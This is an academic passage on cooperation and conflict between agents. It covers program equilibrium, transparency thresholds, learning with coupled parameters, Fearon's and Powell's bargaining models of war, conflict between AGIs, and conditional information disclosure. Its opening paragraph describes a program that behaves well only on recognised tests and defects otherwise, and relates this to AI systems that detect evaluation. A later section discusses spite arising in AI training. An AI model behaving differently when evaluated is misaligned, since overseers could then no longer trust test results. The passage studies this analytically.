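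A player can reveal a great deal through black-box testing and still have room to deviate. Suppose player 2 can't read player 1's program but can run it on a list of test inputs. Player 1 can submit a program that behaves well on every input in the list and defects on all others. Adding more tests doesn't help if the program can recognise a test. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only when the program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test, and they raise the same concern about AI systems that detect when someone is evaluating them. The simulating programs in the previous section avoid the problem because the simulated run and the real one receive the same input.

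The amount of information players have about each other's procedures is a poor guide to whether they can cooperate. A single bit that changes whenever a player departs from the agreement is enough, but even thousands of test results are inadequate if a player can depart without changing any of them.

### How transparency affected cooperation in simulations

Most partial information lies between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore computed what happens with a library of eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that run the opponent against simple test programs and act on the result. One of the four, TitForTatBot, copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot.

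With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. To find out which group a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 random starting mixtures of the eight programs and let a program's share grow whenever it earned more than the average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. When the library included two more programs, one of which cooperates with everything except DupocBot, the proportion reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

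They then blurred the signal each program gets about its opponent. One family of transparency maps makes programs look alike if they act alike against most of the library, and the other does so if their code has a similar structure. The transparency level t is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a signal that leaves one bit of uncertainty has a level of ⅔. They calculated every equilibrium and simulated the populations again for 101 levels from 0 to 1 and several degrees of caution.

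This table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution α | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled among four programs and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level.

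More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. Those with a caution of 1 need full transparency, because any blurring leaves some probability that the other program is one they would defect against. Incautious programs can cooperate at lower transparency when signals are based on code than when they are based on behaviour, and the reverse is true for cautious programs. Two signals that remove the same amount of uncertainty can therefore have different effects, depending on which programs they make hard to tell apart.

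Duclaux and colleagues do not prove that more transparency always means more cooperation. Greater transparency exposes deviations, but it also changes the inputs that programs receive and so may change what they do. The results of some matches between DupocBot and the simulating programs depend on the open question about proof length, and the table assumes that the proofs don't fit within the search limit. If they do fit, full cooperation still wins at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. For the more cautious programs, cooperative equilibria then appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear at higher ones and return at still higher ones.

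### Learning with coupled parameters

The programs in these simulations are fixed, and only their shares of the population change. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, instead let each player adjust its own procedure gradually, as neural networks do in training. Each player chooses a list of numbers, its parameters, and both players' parameters together determine how each of them acts. In the simplest version, each player has one parameter θ, limited to a range such as −5 to 5, and cooperates with probability

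pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The coupling γ sets how strongly one player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. When γ is 0, each player's behaviour depends only on its own parameter.

Each player learns by repeatedly moving its own parameter a little in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose both start at 0, so each cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises its parameter slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises at a rate of ¼ and player 2's at a rate of γ/4. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, player 1's payoff changes at a rate of 2 × γ/4 − ¼, which is positive if γ is above ½. The threshold policies had the same condition, that the other player's cooperation must change at least half as fast as one's own.

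For other symmetric games with two actions, let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting alone and S from cooperating alone. If R + T is greater than P + S, the threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

Players who start near the midpoint learn to cooperate less when γ is below γ* and more when it is above. Todorov and colleagues tested 100 values of γ in each of four games, with 20 starting points for each value, and the switch occurred close to the γ* given by the formula. In their main Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, γ* is 3/7.

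The threshold describes only the direction of small steps, so learning can end at a point that is not an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7 in that game, neither player gains from a small move away from the corner where both parameters are 5 and both players almost always cooperate. But a player who jumped from 5 to −5 would cooperate only about 18% of the time while the other still cooperated about 82% of the time, and its payoff would rise from 3 to about 3.9. With γ = 1.5, no such jump raises a player's payoff, and the corner is an equilibrium. Cooperation at the weaker coupling therefore depends on the players being unable to consider large changes, which is a poor assumption about a player that can redesign its whole procedure.

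In this version, the model imposes the coupling, so a player can't choose to ignore the other's parameter. Todorov and colleagues also test a version with a small neural network, where the players also learn how strongly to respond to each parameter. Players that began with a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs. Those that began with no response to either parameter did not do so reliably, although the same network could represent the cooperative solution. In both these experiments and the similarity experiments, selfish learners could preserve a good deal of conditional cooperation but rarely discovered it.

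### When a change of mind may leak

A player may also cooperate because it believes the other might notice a decision to defect. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, give the example of two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a larger amount p, so the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm decides in private, but believes that a decision to sue will leak with probability ε and that the other firm will then sue as well. If a firm expects the other to cooperate otherwise, suing gains it r but adds an expected loss of εp, so it does better not to sue when εp is greater than r. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

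Such players are translucent, meaning each believes the others might change their strategies if it changed its own. A translucent player is rational if it expects its intended strategy to do at least as well as any alternative, after accounting for how it expects the others to react to the switch. Halpern and Pass contrast this with program equilibrium, where every player's program is known to all. Translucent players don't submit or read programs, and rely only on their beliefs about how the others would respond.

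Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Let cooperation cost a player c and give the other player b. The player expects the other to cooperate with probability β, but to notice a change of plan with probability α and then defect. Cooperating earns βb − c on average and defecting earns (1 − α)βb, so cooperation is better if

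αβb > c.

With b = 2 and c = 1, a player who is sure that the other intends to cooperate needs a detection probability above 0.5. If β is 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.625. The formula fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost is lower.

In many of these experiments, the players are anonymous and interact through computers, so nothing can leak. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge this and suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where they are arguably inappropriate. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. This may well explain human behaviour, but it gives agents that model each other accurately little reason to cooperate. If such an agent knows that its change of mind can't leak, α is 0 and it defects. This mechanism can sustain cooperation between these agents only if a leak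 is really possible and the other side would react to it.

Beliefs about leaks can also justify almost any strategy. Halpern and Pass assume that players are rational in this sense, believe that the others would remain rational even if they themselves switched strategies, and so on. They prove that these assumptions rule out only "minimax dominated" strategies, including any that become minimax dominated after other strategies are eliminated. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma survives because its best payoff is 2, which is higher than defection's worst payoff of 1.

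In the ten-dollar game every demand survives, because any demand can end with nothing. A player may demand six dollars, believing that the other will ask for four but would ask for ten if the player changed its demand. If both players believe this and demand six, both get nothing, though both are rational by this definition.

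## When fighting is the better strategy

In the ten-dollar game, players who fail to agree get nothing, so neither would knowingly choose to disagree. States and armed groups can often fight for the whole prize instead, and may win it. A player with this option will reject any offer that is worse than fighting. It may also make a demand that it knows could start a war.

Fighting is still wasteful because it destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what keeps rational states from agreeing beforehand on a division that both prefer to war. His model assumes little that is specific to states, so it applies to any two players who can fight over something.

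### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both above zero. A therefore expects p − a from war, and B expects 1 − p − b. A prefers a peaceful share x to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers the remaining 1 − x if that is more than 1 − p − b, which means that x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer every division with

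p − a < x < p + b.

This is the bargaining range. Its width, a + b, is the total cost of the war, which the two sides save by settling and can divide between them.

In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each expects $30 from war, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both. An expected gain from fighting therefore doesn't explain a war, because both sides here expect to gain by fighting but would gain more by splitting the money evenly. The lack of a world government to prevent wars isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the players' own costs already give them a reason to settle.

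The costs a and b are relative to how much each state values what is at stake. A state that cares little about the territory has a high cost even if a war would do it little damage. Political scientists call a state "resolved" if its relative cost is low.

The result assumes that there is a single true probability that A wins, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the players can divide the prize as finely as they like. Players who dislike risk have an even wider bargaining range.

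### A demand worth the risk

One reason for war is that the players don't know where the bargaining range ends. Suppose A wins with probability 0.6 and has a cost of 0.1, so it expects 0.5 from war. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, which B accepts or fights over. If B's cost is 0.05, it accepts any demand up to 0.65, and if its cost is 0.3, it accepts any demand up to 0.90. Only two demands are worth considering:

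| A's demand | B's cost is 0.3 | B's cost is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.65** | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 |
| **0.90** | B accepts, A gets 0.90 | B fights, A expects 0.50 |

Let h be the probability that B has the high cost. The larger demand gives A an expected payoff of

0.9h + 0.5(1 − h) = 0.5 + 0.4h,

which is more than 0.65 when h is above 3/8. If h is ½, for example, A expects 0.70 from the risky demand, and war breaks out half the time. Each of these wars wastes 0.15 in total, and A and the low-cost B would both have preferred any division that gave A between 0.5 and 0.65. A may regret its demand afterwards, but the demand was the best one available given what A knew.

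If h is ¼, A still doesn't know B's type but makes the safe demand, so there is no war. Private information therefore doesn't always lead to fighting. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The comparison fits the risky demand well, because the model gives the probability of war, but whether war actually happens depends on which type of B receives the demand.

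B could try to prevent the war by telling A that its cost of fighting is low. But if A lowered its demand whenever B said this, a high-cost B would say it too, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that when announcements are free, they leave A's demand unchanged in every equilibrium where A doesn't choose randomly among demands. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

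A signal of resolve is credible only if it is so burdensome or risky that a less resolved state might not send it. Mobilising an army can meet this test, but largely because it creates a real risk of war, so an attempt to remove uncertainty about a state's resolve can start the fighting.

### Uncertainty about strength

In the example with two possible costs, both sides agree that A wins with probability 0.6. If a mediator gave A 0.6 of the prize, neither side would want to fight, whichever cost B has. More generally, whenever the players are uncertain only about each other's costs, dividing the prize in proportion to their chances of winning leaves each side better off than war. War happens in the example because A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and expects to do better with a risky one.

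Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, gives a test for whether any settlement can rule out war completely. The prize must cover the combined payoffs that the strongest type on each side expects from fighting. In the example with two costs, these payoffs are 0.5 and 0.35, which total less than the prize of 1, so the example passes the test.

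Now suppose two sides are contesting a prize worth 1. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.9, equally matched sides each win with probability 0.5, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong side therefore expects ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting. A settlement that always avoided war would have to give strong sides at least that much on average. It would have to give weak sides as much too, since they could claim to be strong. But the two sides can't both average 0.6 of a prize worth 1, so no such settlement exists. If everyone could see who was strong, the sides could always reach a settlement that both preferred to war. Two strong sides, for example, would each expect 0.4 from war and could split the prize equally.

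Rational players who have the same information should agree on the odds, so Fearon attributes disagreement about them to private information. He uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia as an example. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own recently reformed army. It couldn't correct the Russians' estimate by boasting, because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

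Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that private information can explain long wars, because after a few years of fighting the two sides usually understand each other's strength and determination well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Powell also points out that in the usual models, a player with complete information always prefers satisfying its opponent to fighting, no matter how much it has to concede. Britain in 1939 doesn't fit this pattern, since learning more about Hitler's aims made its leaders surer that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy. Better information made war more likely, so something other than uncertainty must have prevented a deal.

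### Promises that a stronger player would break

A second reason for war is that one side will later have an incentive to break the agreement. Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another next year. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.2 this year and 0.8 next year.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 and A expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would do better if B took 0.8 and A took 0.2 in each year, for totals of 1.6 and 0.4. But next year A could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so whatever A promises now, it won't settle for 0.2 then, and B can count on no more than 0.3. Even if A gives up this year's entire prize, B gets at most 1.3, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from attacking, so it attacks.

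Neither player is uncertain about anything or greedier than the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it would otherwise have to accept a much worse peace once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later.

A slower shift need not lead to war. If A's chance rose only to 0.35, B could secure 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 next year by threatening to fight. With all of this year's prize as well, B would get 1.55 in total, so it would have no reason to attack.

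Powell shows that the same condition explains many such cases. Let M be the payoff that a player can secure by fighting. Leaving aside any discount for future payoffs, bargaining breaks down if

rise in A's M > total to be divided − (A's M now + B's M now).

The right-hand side is the surplus the players can share if they do not fight. In the example, A's M rises by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is more than the surplus of 2 − (0.3 + 1.5) = 0.2.

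An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem even if neither side's army changes. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.8, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. Each side then needs at least 0.7 of the prize to refrain from attacking, so no division can satisfy both. In general, no division is safe if A's probability of winning is more than a + b higher when A attacks first than when B does. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a player killed in one round can't retaliate in the next. Powell's condition covers this case if a decision not to attack is treated as a shift in power, since it gives the other side the chance to strike first.

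Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed the advantage was very large, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

A concession can also shift power if the prize is itself a source of strength, as territory can be. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the weaker side does no worse by conceding gradually than by fighting, so there is no war, even if each loss invites further demands. War becomes a danger when a single piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, Powell calculates that war is certain only if control of the pass changes A's chance of winning by at least 0.1/0.9, or about 11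 percentage points.

War can also result when factions within a state can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose A has two factions, and the one in power keeps 80% of what the state gets and gives the other 20%. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if it makes a deal with B, but an 80% chance if it fights and wins. A wins with probability 0.6, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. A deal that gives A a share x is worth 0.5x to the ruling faction. War is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.37, so the faction wants a share of at least 0.73. B will concede at most 0.64, so the ruling faction fights, even though A as a whole would prefer any share above 0.54 to war. Both factions could gain from a deal if the rival compensated the ruling faction after taking power, but nothing would make it keep a promise to do so.

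Finally, Powell points out that peace can be expensive too. A state that can deter its rival forever may still prefer one war now to paying for a large army every year. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

### Indivisible prizes

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and only one person can be king. In the first example, A expects 0.5 from war and a low-cost B expects 0.35, so if either side gets the whole prize, the other would rather fight.

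Fearon accepts that disputes over indivisible goods could cause war but thinks they rarely do. One state can compensate the other with money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. States can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using a lottery to divide construction contracts between families. When states can't use these methods, he suspects that domestic politics is usually the obstacle.

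Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war, because war is already a lottery for the prize, and a destructive one. If A and B instead draw lots and give A a 60% chance of winning, A's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and B's from 0.35 to 0.4, compared with fighting. The same argument covers players who enjoy risk, since they can have the gamble without the destruction.

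The players have no way to make the loser of the lottery accept the result. If B loses, it gets nothing, but it could still expect 0.35 from going to war. If A loses, it could expect 0.5 from war. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is useless if the loser can go to court anyway.

### Players who want to fight

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends this analysis to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Clifton aims to list every reason why agents that maximise expected utility might end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. The list includes private information and the inability to make binding promises, as in Fearon's account. The main addition is miscoordination, in which a good equilibrium exists but the players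 act on mistaken beliefs about each other's strategies, for instance by making incompatible commitments.

Clifton considers two cases on the full list unlikely. In one, the players correctly expect each other to play a wasteful equilibrium when a better one is available. In the other, a player submits DefectBot because it suspects that its opponent punishes FairBot but not DefectBot.

Conflict may also fail to be costly for a player that wants to hurt the other. Suppose each side values its own payoff minus s times the other's, where s measures its spite. With equal spite on both sides, the bargaining range shrinks from a + b to

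(a + b)(1 − s)/(1 + s).

If A's cost is 0.1, B's is 0.3 and A wins with probability 0.6, players without spite can settle on any share for A between 0.5 and 0.9. With spite s = ⅓, the range is 0.6 to 0.8, half as wide, and A gains as much from the harm war does to B as it loses from its own costs. With s = 1, the range closes because anything that helps one side hurts the other equally. War is then no longer wasteful by the players' own standards, though it may be terrible for everyone else.

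Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely and is more concerned about milder spite, which leaves less room for agreement and so makes every other cause of war more dangerous. A taste for risk has the same effect. So does unforgivingness, where a player would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement except its favourite. Two unforgiving players with different favourites behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

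Preferences like these could arise by accident in AI training. If developers select the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can improve its chances by lowering an opponent's score, even if its own score drops somewhat. A system that learns from human behaviour may also pick up biases towards conflict that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Clifton suggests these possibilities by analogy with models of how spite evolves in animals, and gives no evidence that current training has produced such preferences.

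### Which causes readable procedures remove

Readable programs deal most directly with broken promises. In the two-year example, A and B could submit matching programs that give B 0.8 and A 0.2 each year, and that have B attack immediately if the texts differ. A then gets 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from war, and B gets 1.6 instead of 1.5, so neither gains by submitting something else. The programs can also carry out the result of a shared random draw, which makes a lottery work for an indivisible prize. DiGiovanni and Clifton infer in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* that conditional commitments of this kind always allow an efficient equilibrium if the players have no private information, based on the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues.

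This solution works only if the programs remain binding. Next year A could get 0.7 by fighting, but its program gives it 0.2, so the enforcement must hold even after A has become much stronger and has a lot to gain by escaping the program. Fearon's states fight because they have no such enforcement. Each program must also bind everyone who could start the war, including a faction that hopes to stay in power by starting one.

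When others predict an agent, the procedure they model has to include whatever decides whether and how the agent will change itself. A prediction that A will share the prize is useless if A grows stronger and then rewrites its procedure in a way the prediction didn't cover. Clifton suggests that two AGIs might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This could work if both can verify what they have built and neither keeps the power to overrule it. But an agent that takes the time to build a more trustworthy successor may fall behind one that doesn't. If striking first gives a large advantage, the players also have to read each other's programs before either can attack.

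A delegate's code shows how the delegate will act, but it need not reveal its owner's private information, such as the strength of the owner's army or how much a war would cost. Two owners with very different armies could submit identical programs. Agents whose own decision procedures can be predicted reveal more, because anyone who can run B's procedure on a demand for 0.90 will find out whether B fights.

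If A can learn B's type in this way, it demands 0.90 from a high-cost B and 0.65 from a low-cost B, and war never happens. When both types are equally likely, A's expected payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.775. B gains nothing, because its expected payoff stays at 0.10 if it is high-cost and 0.35 if it is low-cost. When the probability of a high-cost B is only ¼, A would make the safe demand of 0.65 even without knowing B's type. Being readable then prevents no wars and lowers the high-cost B's payoff from 0.35 to 0.10. B may therefore have good reason to stay opaque even when openness would guarantee peace, unless it can reveal its information on condition that A doesn't exploit it.

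Verification may also have limits. Clifton notes that a complex agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations. Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or make credible promises. Partial progress toward credible commitments could do harm, since an agent whose commitments are more credible may make more threats and so carry out more of them.

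Even if agents could disclose everything and bind themselves perfectly, they would still have to choose among efficient agreements, as in the ten-dollar game. If A's program accepts no less than 0.62 and a low-cost B's program gives up no more than 0.55, they fight, even though each can see exactly why. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore conclude that devices for commitment and disclosure are not enough to ensure cooperation.

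Reading a spiteful player's code doesn't make it less spiteful either, but it shows the other side how much room for agreement is left. With s = ⅓ on both sides, a binding agreement that gives A 0.7 is still better than war for both. Better promises and better information can help unless the spite is so strong that no agreement is better than war for both. In that case, the only remedy is to change what the players want.

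## Revealing private information on condition

A program can act on private facts without revealing them, because it can receive them as separate inputs. Game theorists call these facts the player's type.

A player that discloses its type can prevent a war caused by a risky demand, but the other side may then use this information to offer the least the player would accept or to attack a weak point in the player's defences. The player may still agree to disclose its type if the other side first commits to doing neither.

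### When the strong can prove their strength

Sometimes no such condition is needed. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and B's army is equally likely to be strong or weak. B wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so B expects 0.6 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak. A makes a single offer. Offering B 0.6 avoids war and leaves A with 0.4. Offering 0.2 gives A 0.8 if B is weak, but if B is strong, it fights and A expects 0.2. The low offer is worth 0.5 to A on average, so A makes it and a strong B goes to war. A prefers the low offer whenever the probability that B is strong is below ⅔.

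Now suppose B can prove its strength without using any resources. A strong B loses nothing by doing so, because A then offers it 0.6, and it gains if A offers even slightly more. If a strong B always provides proof, A can infer that a silent B is weak and offer it 0.2, which it accepts, so war never happens.

The same reasoning works with more types. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets it out for firms and credits it to a 1981 paper by Milgrom. Suppose a firm's product is worth $100, $200 or $300 with equal probability, and customers pay what they expect it to be worth. If every firm stayed silent, customers would pay $200, so a firm with a $300 product would prove its quality. Customers would then pay silent firms $150, so a firm with a $200 product would prove its quality too. Only the $100 firm stays silent, and customers infer from its silence that its product is worth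 $100. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling can hurt weak players. If B were strong with probability 0.8, A would offer 0.6 to be safe, and a weak B would get 0.6 as well. Once strong armies can prove their strength, a weak B gets only 0.2. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies disclosure to someone who would use the information to take the whole surplus, and finds that in some equilibria a player does worse when it has evidence to disclose than when it has none.

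Unravelling also depends on everyone knowing that proof is available. Suppose a strong B lacks proof half the time. A silent B is then strong with probability ⅓, so A still makes the low offer, and war breaks out whenever a strong B has no proof. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes how a seller of poor goods benefits from the same doubt, because buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad test result or had an inconclusive one. Disclosure may also fail if the act itself reduces the discloser's payoff. In the war example, even a tiny reduction would stop a strong B that expects no more than 0.6 from A.

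### Proof that exposes a weak point

Unravelling can fail even when proof is free and everyone knows it exists. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) add a weak point to B's defences, equally likely to be in either of two places. A can launch a sneak attack on one of the two places whether or not there is a war. Suppose A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.15 if A attacks the right place, while A loses 0.1 if it attacks the wrong one. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.025 on average. But inspectors who verify the strength of B's army also see the weak point.

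If a strong B lets the inspectors in, it gets 0.6 from the settlement and then loses 0.15 to the attack. It does better to stay silent and fight. A therefore can't infer anything from silence, so it makes the low offer, and a strong B goes to war as before.

B could instead admit inspectors only if A has committed itself to a particular settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. Suppose the settlement gives a strong B 0.65 and a weak B 0.25:

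| | A, on average | Strong B | Weak B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | 0.50 | 0.60, by war | 0.20 |
| **Strong B discloses unconditionally** | 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| **Disclosure on condition** | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Conditional disclosure is better than no disclosure for A and both types of B. A would gain even more if a strong B disclosed unconditionally, which is why a strong B refuses to.

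*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), the earlier version of the paper, cites a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that helps explain the failure. Full unravelling is certain if no cycle of types exists in which each would like to pass for the next. A weak army would like to pass for a strong one, but not the reverse, so strength alone creates no cycle. Weak points do create one, because a B whose weak point is in the first place would like A to believe it is in the second, and vice versa.

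If inspectors could verify B's strength without seeing the weak point, ordinary unravelling would again be enough. But partial disclosure doesn't always help. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors camp on a mountain, and warriors who camp higher are tougher. If there is a battle, the enemy tries to land its troops as close to the camp as possible, but must guess where it is. The village wants them to land high up, far from its homes, so villages with low camps keep quiet to make the enemy guess too high. In equilibrium, about 62% of possible villages stay silent and fight, even though they could have disclosed any part of what they knew.

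### The folk theorem for conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues to players with private types. Nature draws the types from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and each player learns only its own. Each player then submits a device with two rules. The disclosure rule determines which other players learn the player's type, depending on the devices they submitted. The action rule picks an action based on those devices, a shared random signal and any types the others have disclosed to the player. Both rules depend on which devices the others submitted rather than on what those devices decide, so no device has to wait for another.

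The solution concept is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given the probabilities of the others' types and the strategy each type uses. Let xⱼ(tⱼ) be the payoff that player j expects when its type is tⱼ. The theorem states that the payoffs of these equilibria are exactly those that meet two conditions:

- They are feasible, meaning that some rule for choosing everyone's actions, given all the types and the shared signal, produces them.
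- They are interim individually rational. For each player j, the others have a punishment τ, which may depend on their own types, such that for every type tⱼ

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max over aⱼ of E[ uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ) | tⱼ ].

Here t is the full list of types, and E is the average over the others' types. "Interim" means that player j knows its own type but not the others' types. The same punishment has to work against every type of player j, so the others can use it without knowing which type they face.

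To prove that every such payoff is attainable, suppose all players submit agreed devices, which disclose the players' types to one another and carry out the agreed actions if no one has submitted a different device. If player j alone submits a different device, the others still share their types among themselves, but they disclose nothing to player j and play τ. By the second condition, no type of player j gains from this. In the war example, refusing to settle is a sufficient punishment because it leaves a strong B with 0.6, a weak B with 0.2 and A with 0.4 on average, all less than they get from the settlement.

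Because the devices act on verified types, a player can't gain by claiming to be another type. Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that can't disclose anything. Her equilibria must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would do better if the other players mistook it for a different one. The settlement above fails this test, because a weak B would rather have 0.65 than 0.25. Without verification, a settlement that always kept the peace would have to give a weak B at least 0.6 too. That would leave A with at most 0.4, less than the 0.5 it can expect from its low offer.

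DiGiovanni and Clifton are mainly interested in ex post efficiency, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible once all the types are known. The theorem covers only efficient payoffs that also meet the second condition, although they describe it as covering all efficient payoffs. For example, giving A the whole prize is efficient but fails the condition, because a strong B would rather fight. In a finite game, at least one efficient payoff always meets the condition. To find one, we can start from any equilibrium of the original game and, for each combination of types, replace a wasteful outcome with an efficient Pareto improvement. No type then expects less than before, so the second condition still holds.

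Other equilibria can leave a player worse off than without the devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton's own settlement gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning. If B is strong with probability ¼, A expects 0.6 from this settlement, but would expect 0.65 from making its low offer if neither side had a device. A still accepts the settlement because B's device would otherwise go to war, leaving A with 0.5.

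### Bargaining without verification

A classic theorem about trade shows how much verification contributes. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows its own valuation and treats the other's as an independent random draw. Every valuation within a certain range is possible for each of them, and the two ranges overlap. The theorem states that no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which:

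- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then
- each trader, knowing its own valuation, expects no loss from taking part
- no outsider contributes money.

To cover every possible set of bargaining rules, it is enough to study procedures in which both traders report their valuations honestly. Whatever strategies the traders use under a given set of rules, a coordinator could ask for their valuations and carry out those strategies for them, and neither would have a reason to lie.

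Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer can claim a slightly lower valuation than it has, so it will report honestly only if its expected payoff rises with its valuation v at a rate equal to its probability of trading. If the two trade whenever the buyer's valuation is higher, that probability is v, so the buyer must expect at least v²/2, which averages ⅙ over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller also needs ⅙ on average. But trade creates only ⅙ on average, so an outsider would have to contribute the other ⅙.

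In this example, the best possible procedure produces a trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least ¼ higher than the seller's. The traders can achieve this if each names a price and they trade at the average whenever the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a valuation of 0.40 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a valuation of 0.60 offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.20. The procedure misses 44% of worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable, so it still captures 84% of the possible gains. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half of the gains, for any distributions of valuations, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

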